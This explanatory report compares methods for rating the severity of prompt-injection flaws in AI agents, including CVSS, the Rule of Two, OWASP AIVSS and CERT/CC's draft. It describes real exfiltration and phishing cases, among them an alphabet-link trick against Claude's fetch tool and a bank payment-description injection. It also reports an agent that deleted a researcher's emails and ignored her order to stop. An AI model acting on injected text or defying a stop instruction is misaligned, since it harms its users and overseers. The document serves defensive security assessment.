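Suppose the manufacturer runs a second assistant that only answers questions from the staff handbook. Employees open it with the same login as the first assistant and ask about the same office matters, such as parental leave and travel expenses. An attacker who controls the handbook assistant can only make it give wrong answers, but one who controls the first assistant can make it search the shared drive and email the results to a stranger. A rater who looked only at the deployment boundary and the domain would still give both assistants the same grade.

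CVSS reflects part of this difference. In a low-stakes domain, an outsider's email that fully corrupts an assistant's answers scores 5.7. If the email can also steal everything the assistant can read, the confidentiality impact rises from 0 to 0.56. With an ordinary confidentiality requirement, the equation becomes:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.56)] = 4.386

Adding the exploitability of 3.887 gives 8.273, which rounds up to **8.3**. The score rises by 2.6 points, more than twice the reduction from requiring a login, and the rating moves from medium to high. AIVSS is meant to capture more of the difference by scoring ten features of the agent.

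### Steps in reach

Each row of this table adds an ability to the row above. The grades assume a low-stakes subject and a channel that outsiders can easily write to.

| What the system can do | What an injection can achieve | Grade if a person reliably checks each action | Grade if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from material that isn't secret | Mislead the reader | Low | Low |
| Read private data | Mislead the reader with the help of true private details | Medium | Medium |
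| Send data out | Steal whatever the system can read | Medium | High |
| Change records or spend money | Delete files, alter accounts or pay the attacker | High | Critical |

The first two rows have the same grade in both columns because there is no action to approve. The low grade differs from CVSS, under which an attack this easy scores at least 4.6 (medium) if it does any damage.

Reading private data doesn't by itself give the attacker anything, since the answer goes to a user who is entitled to it. Some banks accept read-only access. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting automated agents in customers' accounts, and that many banks permit only limited, read-only access to certain tools. However, the bank controls only what the agent does inside the account.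 An agent that can also browse the web may still be able to send a balance it reads there to someone else.

An agent that can spend money is worth attacking even if it has no access to confidential data. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. This is evidence that attackers have tried this, but not that any payments went through. The amount at risk depends on the agent's spending limit, so an agent with a prepaid card holding €50 should get a lower severity rating than one with access to the company's bank account.

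Severity also depends on whether the damage can be undone. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) regarded permission to write, delete or change system settings as risky, but also considered the possible consequences and whether they could undo them. For example, an attack that deletes files is mostly a nuisance if the files stay in a recycle bin for a month.

The names of an agent's tools can be misleading, so a rater should list what each tool does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) sorts tools by whether they read, create, modify, delete, send, spend, execute code or control something physical. When a language model sorted the tools from their descriptions, a simulated ban on each type of action missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped. Tools that execute code need particular care because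 code can read, send and delete whatever its permissions allow.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the best-known test for data theft. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one system:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

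To steal data, an attacker needs content to carry the instruction, data worth stealing and a route by which to receive that data. EchoLeak had all three. A system with all three should be rated high for data theft, regardless of who can log in, and removing any one of them is a good reason to lower that rating.

Filtering untrusted content doesn't count as removing it. Willison calls a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's detectors on 8,400 emails, some of which differed from the others only in a clause that falsely claimed the user's authority. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The clause looks like ordinary business correspondence, and only someone who knows what the user authorised can tell that it is false.

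A way to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove, but designers can overlook one. According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link can carry data to an attacker. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. Such an email could contain an outside image, and opening the email could send the attacker links for downloading the user's files, even though the message itself never left the user's inbox.

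Lists of approved sites have failed too. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which researchers bought. The default list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a few sites, but one was Anthropic's own file-upload service, where an attacker could have files sent to their own account. A list of approved sites justifies a lower grade only if someone has checked that outsiders can't receive data at any of them.

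### One rule in one tool

An attack on Anthropic's Claude chatbot in 2026 shows how much can depend on a single tool. The chatbot remembers details from earlier conversations and can fetch web pages. To prevent data theft, Anthropic allowed it to visit only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. This restriction should have stopped an attacker from making the chatbot visit an address containing private details.

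But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out the user's details by following the links in order. Willison recounts that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

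The fix closed this route without changing who could use Claude, what they could ask about or what it remembered about them. A rater who considered only the deployment boundary and the domain could not have known that the system was more dangerous before the fix than after it. How much the attacker could take depended on the memories, and in this demonstration it was fairly little. The loss could have been far worse if Claude had the same tool and access to a company's files.

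### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete customer records, but has no way to send anything out, doesn't meet its conditions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such agents by adding changes to the outside world. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
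- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a file or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously, and Meta requires human approval or another reliable check for it.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer can let it read only messages from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (removing C). The manufacturer's assistant has all three properties. Removing A would stop it from summarising enquiries from new customers, and removing B would leave it with no mailbox to read, so the most practical choice is to remove C by restricting where it can send messages.

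Meta counts properties per session because a new session starts with an empty context, without the previous session's instructions. Instructions can carry over between sessions that share a memory, so a rater should treat those sessions as one.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sealed test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

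With Ayzenberg's answer, the rule still holds, but B is harder to judge. A rater has to decide which systems matter before counting the properties, and that is most of what rating impact involves. The count also doesn't reflect scale, since an agent that can spend €10 and one that can spend €1 million may have the same three properties. The rule is useful for identifying designs that need a high grade or another control, but it can't be used to rank the systems within each group.

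### False answers that steal nothing

Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, had an assistant that could summarise recent payments. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how an attacker could send a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Their security company, Blue41, found the flaw during testing.

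The attack needed untrusted content and gained credibility from the customer's private data, but it didn't need a way to send data out. The assistant could pass under the trifecta or the Rule of Two because it has only two of the three properties. The hospital pharmacy's assistant has only one and would pass more easily, yet it could still recommend a fatal dose.

Meta acknowledges this limit, listing misinformation in the agent's response among the "lower consequence" outcomes that the rule doesn't address, though that label is wrong in medicine. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests, has a similar limit. According to the OpenAI help page that Willison quotes, an injection can still affect the accuracy of a response.

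Stricter control of tools doesn't solve the problem either. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a policy, enforced outside the model, that checked every tool call. The policy eliminated data theft and unauthorised changes, but an injected model could still put harmful content into actions it was permitted to take, such as writing a false report or sending an email with a phishing link.

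People are also bad at noticing when an agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one type of attack, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's hiring recommendation. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed the attacks, and experts were more susceptible in some scenarios.

A rater should therefore grade each channel twice, once for the worst false answer and once for the worst action, and keep the higher grade. The five questions about a bad answer determine the first grade, and the steps the system can take determine the second. The higher grade comes from the false answer for the pharmacy's assistant and from the action for the manufacturer's.

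### When human approval works

Meta accepts human approval as a substitute for removing a property, so the rating can depend heavily on whether people refuse bad requests. The approval step has to be part of the software. Telling the model to ask first doesn't count, because the model may not follow the instruction. An agent told to confirm before acting started deleting a safety researcher's real emails, and Yan reports that it also ignored her when she told it to stop.

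The person also needs the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and the request looks normal because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

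They tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
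| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information clearly helped, although the gap between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, users still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. If an injected agent made five such requests and the decisions were independent, the chance that the user would approve at least one would be 1 − 0.758^5, or about 75 per cent. A user who has just refused a suspicious request may be more careful with the next, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal.

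The benefit of asking for approval also depends on which actions trigger a request. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, asking for approval of the most severe actions added no protection, because the policy had already blocked them. Asking whenever untrusted content had influenced a permitted action cut the success rate of one class of attack from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent. This required about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks, and the benefit shrank when the researchers assumed that reviewers got tired.

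### Approval by habit

Reviewers tire as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

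Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real developers. Still, other evidence supports the figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar requests when they were tired or short of time.

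Yan's results are less bleak. In a simulated day, 34 people without a software background had to approve each of an agent's actions, and they allowed 40.3 per cent of those that went beyond the task. They nearly always allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third let the agent read their bank transactions. The actions came from an overeager agent rather than an attacker, and some were harmless.

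The proportion of bad requests probably explains much of the gap between the studies. Seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond the task, and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. An office worker may approve thousands of genuine requests before the first malicious one, so Anthropic's figure is the better guide for a system that often asks for approval.

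Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A rater should look at the rules people set rather than the options the product offers.

### How much credit approval deserves

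If an attack succeeds only after the user approves it, CVSS counts the approval as user interaction and lowers the score by about one point, however often users approve. Approval should likewise lower an exposure rating by at most one step, and only if the software enforces it, asks for it rarely, and shows the exact recipient, the content, and where the content came from. The firm should also plant harmful requests from time to time and count how many its employees approve. If they approve most of them, the rating should not be lowered.

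An automated check may deserve more credit than a tired reviewer. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the other 11 per cent would have gone through. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

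Anthropic's results on prompt injection are better still. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 10 attempts in each of 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, and attacks adapted to the newer ones might succeed more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

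The manufacturer's email row stays at high while the assistant can write to anyone without approval. If the firm required approval only for messages to new outside addresses, employees would see few requests and might read them. The firm could lower the grade for data theft to medium if the approval screen showed the full message and the source of every attachment, and if employees did well when tested with planted requests. It would also have to block routes that can send data out without an approval request, such as images and links.

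## Published scoring methods and where they disagree

FIRST designed CVSS for software flaws in general, and several organisations have since published severity ratings specifically for AI. These methods disagree about how much requiring a login should lower a rating, and most take little or no account of the subject the system is asked about. As a result, the same flaw can be rated medium under one method and critical under another.

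### What the attacker gets and whether anyone has to click

Microsoft uses its classification to triage reported flaws in its own products. It rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the rating is Important, one level lower.

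EchoLeak needed no click, so it is Critical on this scale. SearchLeak needed one, which should make it Important, but Microsoft labelled it critical. Microsoft can do this because the classification is only a guideline, and it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. An outsider who applies the two rows as fixed rules will sometimes rate a flaw differently than Microsoft's staff do.

The classification also covers attackers who can only influence what the model generates. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced the scheme, says severity then depends on who is affected. If only the attacker sees the manipulated response, the report is out of scope. The severity is higher if other users see the response or are affected by decisions based on it. This supports the low grade for the manufacturer's chat box, where an employee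 who tricks the assistant usually affects nobody else.

The prompt injection rows include no criterion for subject matter. One altered page could make the hospital pharmacy's assistant give ten times the correct dose, and another could make the library's chatbot give the wrong opening hours. Both influence the output another user sees, but neither steals data or performs a privileged action, so neither meets the published conditions for Critical or Important.

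Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, but it decides only whether a report is in scope and doesn't rate its severity. None of its 11 content categories is for dangerous medical or financial advice. The closest is false or misleading content intended to deceive the public, which doesn't describe telling one nurse the wrong dose. The list isn't exhaustive, so Microsoft could still investigate such a case.

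It makes sense for a vendor to leave out the domain, because it can't know whether a customer will use an office assistant to plan parties or discharge patients. The customer, who knows the intended use, has to add the domain itself, as it does with a CVSS base score.

The method also has no term for whether the attacker needs a login. An attack that uses a file to silently steal an employee's data is Critical whether a colleague plants the file or a stranger emails it. CVSS would score the colleague's attack about one point lower.

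In the prompt injection rows of Microsoft's classification, severity depends on the type of access an attack gains, but not on how sensitive the data is. Stealing a colleague's lunch order and stealing their diagnosis both count as taking another user's data. Elsewhere in the classification, Microsoft rates a flaw that reveals what another user typed as Important if the text is confidential and Low if it is general or public. A firm that adopts the scheme could reasonably apply the same distinction to prompt injection.

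A rater also has to choose the right category. According to Microsoft, adding a command that makes the model do a completely different task is a vulnerability, but adding irrelevant information to a prompt is not. The false captions that misled models in the surgical video experiment were mostly statements, not commands, so they may fit better under "input perturbation", altering a valid input so that the model consistently gets the answer wrong, with a demonstrable effect on security. Prompt injection and input perturbation have the same Critical and Important rows, so the choice shouldn't change the grade unless the rater rejects the report for containing no command.

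### Adding the agent's abilities to a CVSS score

Microsoft's prompt injection rows don't distinguish between an agent that can do one privileged thing and an agent that can do a hundred. AIVSS tries to measure this difference. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. OWASP gives the formula as:

Score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

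- B is the flaw's base score in CVSS version 4.0.
- F is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent. Each is 0, 0.5 or 1.
- T stands for exploit maturity. It is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- M stands for mitigation. It is 1 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

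The factors increase the CVSS score, B, by part of 10 − B, the difference between that score and the top of the scale. OWASP justifies the increase by arguing that the same SQL injection flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

OWASP tells raters not to put CVSS 3.1 scores into the AIVSS formula, because CVSS 4.0 replaces "scope" with separate measures of impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems. The 7.5 for a stranger who corrupts a chatbot's answers is a version 3.1 score, so a rater would have to rescore that attack in version 4.0 before using AIVSS.

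In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the document database that a public-relations agent searches, and the agent leaks internal company data. The CVSS base score is 5.8 (medium), partly because the attack is complex and requires those privileges. The table gives the agent's ten factors.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Insider example |
|---|---|---|
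| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services | 0.5 |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | Decides from broad signals about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Acts for reasons nobody can trace | 1 |
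| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can switch between roles or customers' accounts | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 1 |
| **Total (F)** | | **7.5** |

OWASP assumes that a proof of concept exists and that there is no effective mitigation, so T is 0.97 and M is 1. The increase is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.056, and the total is 8.856, which rounds to **8.9** (high).

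Some of the factor scores are debatable. OWASP gives this agent a full point for self-modification because it retrieves text from a poisoned database. But OWASP's definition reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and execute code, and searching a database does none of these. With a zero for that factor, the score would be 8.4, which is still high, but similar disagreements can change the severity band in other cases.

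### Why the internal discount nearly disappears

AIVSS counts a login only through B, since CVSS lowers the base score if the attacker needs an account. The formula then shrinks that reduction. If *k* stands for F/10 × T, the score before mitigation is:

B + (10 − B) × *k* = 10*k* + (1 − *k*) × B

The term 10*k* is the same for every flaw in a given agent at the same exploit maturity. The base score B is multiplied by 1 − *k*, so any difference between two base scores shrinks by the same factor. With F at 7.5 and T at 0.97, *k* is 0.7275 and about 27 per cent of the difference remains.

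In another of OWASP's examples, anyone on the internet can inject instructions into an agent and make it infect internal systems. This attack needs no account and severely damages several systems. Its base score is 9.4, compared with 5.8 for the insider example, where the attacker needs privileged access and does less harm. If both agents had the insider example's factors, the scores would be 9.8 and 8.9, so the gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.9.

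Two more examples show how much a login requirement changes the score. In one, a compromised software library lets an attacker take over the machine that runs the agent. In the other, an ordinary user exploits administrator credentials that an agent has kept from an earlier session. Their CVSS 4.0 vectors differ only in the privileges the attacker needs. The base score is 9.3 (critical) if the attacker needs no privileges and 8.7 (high) if the attacker needs an ordinary account. For an agent with an F of 8 and a T of 0.97, these scores rise to 9.8 and 9.7, so the login requirement lowers the score by only about 0.1 points and both flaws are critical.

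The formula shrinks every difference in B, including differences in harm. If one flaw lets a stranger slightly distort an agent's answers and another lets a stranger steal all its data, the formula brings their scores closer together. With F at 10 and T at 1, every flaw scores 10 before mitigation. One could argue that how the attacker got in matters less once an agent can do almost anything, but that doesn't justify shrinking differences in harm.

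The formula also sets a high minimum score. In an agent with the insider example's factors, 10*k* is 7.275, so every flaw rates at least high before mitigation. CVSS scores a flaw zero if it gives an attacker no new ability, but AIVSS, applied literally, would raise that zero to 7.3. A rater should therefore confirm that a finding has a real impact before using the formula.

For an internal assistant, it is better to look at B and F separately, because B shows the effect of the login and F shows how much the agent might add. Similarly, when the increase is much larger than the base score, OWASP recommends that the firm restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the original flaw.

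However, those restrictions change the score very little. If the firm in the insider example required approval for every action, the autonomy factor would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 8.9 to 8.4. That reduction may be too small if reviewers catch harmful actions, although it is about right if they approve requests out of habit.

### Strong mitigation caps the score at 6.7

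The mitigation factor (M) changes the score much more than the login does. It multiplies everything, including the CVSS base, so strong mitigation (an M of 0.67) lowers the maximum score from 10 to 6.7. A system with strong mitigation therefore can't be rated higher than medium, whatever it controls and whoever can reach it. Partial mitigation lowers the maximum to 8.3, which rules out a critical rating.

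OWASP set 0.67 as the lowest value of M because it judged that no mitigation can remove all the risk an agent adds. It wanted to stop the score from falling too far, but the number also limits how high the score can go. OWASP describes the value as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well mitigation works.

All ten worked examples use an M of 1, so none shows the cap. With strong mitigation, the internet-facing agent that infects internal systems would fall from 9.9 to 6.6. The unmitigated insider attack scores 8.9, so the firm would fix it first. That order is sensible if the mitigation works, but if somebody has exaggerated it, the firm would dangerously delay fixing the agent.

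By default, OWASP gives a mitigation no credit. For a mitigation to count as "strong", someone must have validated it, and the system must be able to enforce it consistently under real operating conditions. Where possible, it should also fail closed, meaning the system blocks the action if the mitigation breaks. Instructions in the system prompt don't qualify as strong, since every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed in the experiment with more than 20,000 attacks. A program that prevents an assistant from contacting outside addresses might qualify as strong against data theft but not against false answers, so the rater should choose M separately for each kind of harm.

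A rater may also be tempted to count a login twice, treating it as partial mitigation when it has already lowered B because the attacker needs an account. For the agent with an F of 8, the login lowered the final score by only about 0.1 points. Treating it as partial mitigation too would lower the score another 1.6 points, from 9.7 to 8.1, and move the flaw from critical to high.

### Subject matter in AIVSS and its alternatives

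OWASP's ten factors don't include domain. Critical systems appear only in the definition of autonomy. An agent gets half a point if it acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical areas, and a full point if it does so in production or critical systems. An agent that orders office stationery without approval is running in production, so it can get the same full point as one that runs a waterworks.

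One of OWASP's examples is an attack on a waterworks, in which malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent, and the agent shuts down a city's water supply and starts an automated decontamination. The base score is 6.9 (medium), and an F of 7.5 raises it to 9.2 (critical). Half a point of autonomy accounts for only 0.15 of that 2.3-point increase. By comparison, a high integrity requirement in CVSS 3.1 adds 1.8 points to the score of an attack that fully corrupts a public chatbot's answers.

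The waterworks case also scores slightly lower than the case of an attacker who impersonates someone to extort a chief executive, which scores 9.3. OWASP says to ignore differences within a severity band, so the two count as equally severe, though most people in the city would consider the waterworks case worse.

Raising B to reflect the domain wouldn't help much, because the formula would shrink that increase too. With the waterworks' factors, an extra 1.8 points in B would add only about 0.5 to the result.

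OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a repository page with the same name, describes a different design that includes the domain. One of its metrics, Decision Criticality, covers safety, financial loss, damage to reputation and disruption to operations. A medical diagnosis system without proper safeguards gets between 0.7 and 1 for safety. The design also uses the CVSS requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds one for effects on society. A firm that reports an "AIVSS score" should say which version it used, since the domain could affect the score a lot in one and hardly at all in the other.

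A third approach avoids a numerical score. SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, leads the rater through a few questions to a decision about how soon to act. OWASP is working on an SSVC method to use alongside AIVSS. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, asks three questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
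- How independently does the agent act?
- How much harm could a compromise do?

The table shows the draft's decisions when a method of attack is public but nobody is known to be using it.

| Agent | Contained harm | Significant harm | Critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot: closely supervised, can't execute code | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist: autonomous within one area | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
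| Prime mover: broadly autonomous, can direct other systems | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

"Scheduled" means fixing the flaw during routine maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means fixing it sooner. Critical harm includes physical harm and threats to public safety. The pharmacy's assistant is a copilot because it has no tools, but it could cause critical harm, so the decision is out-of-cycle. The library's chatbot is also a copilot, but it could cause only contained harm, so the decision is scheduled. The decisions differ because of the systems' domains, whereas Microsoft's prompt injection rows make no distinction between the two systems.

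CERT/CC's draft has no term for who can reach the system, so a firm would have to add one. The format makes that easy because every combination has its own row. A manager who thinks a decision is wrong can dispute that row without arguing about a formula.

### Attacks with similar scores

Existing scoring systems may also distinguish poorly between attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected eight attacks of each of seven types, 56 in total. The types included prompt injection, jailbreaks, and attacks that copy a model or poison its training data. They scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's older risk rating and DREAD, a method that Microsoft researchers popularised.

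The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI to score the attacks because hiring experts to score so many in four systems would have taken too long. Each model scored the attacks independently. The researchers averaged the three scores for each factor, rounded the result and reviewed the models' reasoning. They also measured how much each factor varied between attacks. For numerical factors, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories, they used entropy, which is zero if every attack has the same value and higher if the values are evenly spread.

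The scores varied very little from attack to attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the factors are unsuitable for attacks on language models, especially factors with a fixed set of values, as in CVSS. More general factors distinguished the attacks better.

The method may have produced some of this similarity. Averaging three scores and rounding the result tends to remove extreme values. The researchers also rated attacks without tying each one to a particular organisation's system. A faulty line of code in one product might have a fixed impact, but the same prompt injection could be harmless to the library's chatbot and very damaging to the manufacturer's email assistant. If nobody specifies the system, scores for the factors that depend on it are unlikely to vary much.

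The models' scores also weren't always reliable. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested the method on nine known software flaws, and the models reproduced the full CVSS assessment for seven. For one of the other two, CVE-2019-9042, the models said the attacker needed no privileges, while the official assessment requires an administrator's. That error raises the CVSS score from 7.2 to 9.8. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, but such changes are unlikely to explain why an attacker would no longer need an administrator's account. A firm that uses a language model to rate its systems should have a person check the privileges field in particular.

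### Scoring the whole path of an attack

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) accept that CVSS distinguishes poorly between individual attacks and propose scoring complete attack paths in a particular system instead. Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and uses outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases. They consider attackers who want to interfere with medical procedures, leak records or cut off access to them.

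Each attacker goal has a tree of the steps that could lead to it. Each step gets an exploitability value, calculated with the CVSS 3.1 equation from a comparable known flaw. If the attacker can choose between several steps, the tree uses the value of the easiest one, which is the highest, and if the attacker has to complete them all, it uses the value of the hardest. Damage is counted only once, when the attacker reaches the goal.

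In the prompt injection branch for medical procedures, the attacker first has to gain control of the channel that carries prompts. There are five ways to do this:

| Way in | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Hijack a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal a key that gives programs access | 2.07 |

The easiest first step is to hijack a computer, which has a value of 3.89. The attacker then injects the prompt directly or indirectly. Both methods also have a value of 3.89, so the whole path does too. Severe damage to integrity adds 3.60, which brings the path's score to 7.5 after rounding up.

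Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculate the path with four sets of defences. They leave the CVSS integrity requirement at its ordinary level, although the attacker's goal is to interfere with medical treatment. The last column below shows the results with a high requirement.

| Defences | Exploitability | Published score | With a high integrity requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) | 9.3 (critical) |
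| Make users' computers harder to hijack | 2.84 | 6.5 (medium) | 8.3 (high) |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |
| Clean up and separate the text that reaches the model | 2.22 | 5.9 (medium) | 7.7 (high) |
| Harden all five ways in and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |

In the published scores, every set of defences lowers the path's severity to medium, but none does if the requirement is high. A hospital that has hardened all five entry points may therefore still have a high-severity problem, depending on the domain its system is asked about.

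The tree gives direct and indirect injection the same score, and it requires the attacker to take over the prompt channel before either one. Someone who types into a clinician's session needs that access, but someone who poisons an outside knowledge base doesn't, because the assistant will fetch the poisoned page by itself. Hardening the five ways in therefore doesn't stop the second attacker. If the tree had a separate branch for this attack, that branch would stay at 7.5 after the hospital had secured every account and computer, and so would the overall score.

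The score of 5.9 for systems that clean up and separate text is also doubtful. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that these defences make the attack complex, but didn't test them against an attacker. If an attack adapted to them works reliably, its complexity is still low under CVSS, and the score should stay at 7.5.

Adding human approval doesn't lower the score further, because the score depends only on the hardest stage of the path, which is already the five ways in. The researchers see this as useful because it discourages a hospital from paying twice for the same reduction. But counting only the hardest step can overstate the risk of a long path. If an attack has two independent steps that each succeed half the time, both succeed only a quarter of the time, so a second obstacle reduces the risk even if it is no harder than the first. Counting only the easiest way in can understate the risk,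 because a system with five weak entrances is easier to break into than a system with one.

Before any defences, the paths' scores varied little, with 13 of the 15 branches across the three goals scoring 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks work over a network with low complexity, no privileges and no action by a victim, and that each goal severely damages exactly one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS scores all such combinations the same. Nagaraja and Bahsi see the scores mainly as a way to compare defences, and rely on the trees to show where each path is weak.

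### Arithmetic on grades

The trees combine steps by picking the highest or lowest value, which requires only that the values be in the right order. Many other methods add, multiply or average grades, which also requires knowing how far apart the grades are. Grades such as low, medium and high are ordinal, meaning that they show that high is worse than medium but not by how much.

Suppose a firm grades annual likelihood from 1 to 3, where 1 is below 10 per cent, 2 is 10 to 50 per cent and 3 is above 50 per cent. It also grades losses from 1 to 3, where 1 is below €10,000, 2 is €10,000 to €1 million and 3 is above €1 million. It then multiplies the two grades, as many risk matrices do.

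| Attack | Likelihood | Loss | Product of grades | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers talk a public chatbot into unauthorised discounts | 60% (grade 3) | €20,000 (grade 2) | 6 | €12,000 |
| A stranger's email makes an internal assistant pay a false invoice | 5% (grade 1) | €5 million (grade 3) | 3 | €250,000 |

The product scores the discounts as twice as bad as the false invoice, although the expected loss from the invoice is about 20 times as large. Averaging the grades gives 2.5 for the discounts and 2 for the invoice, which is also the wrong order. If the firm had labelled its loss grades 1, 2 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the products would be 6 and 10, and the ranking would reverse even though the attacks were the same.

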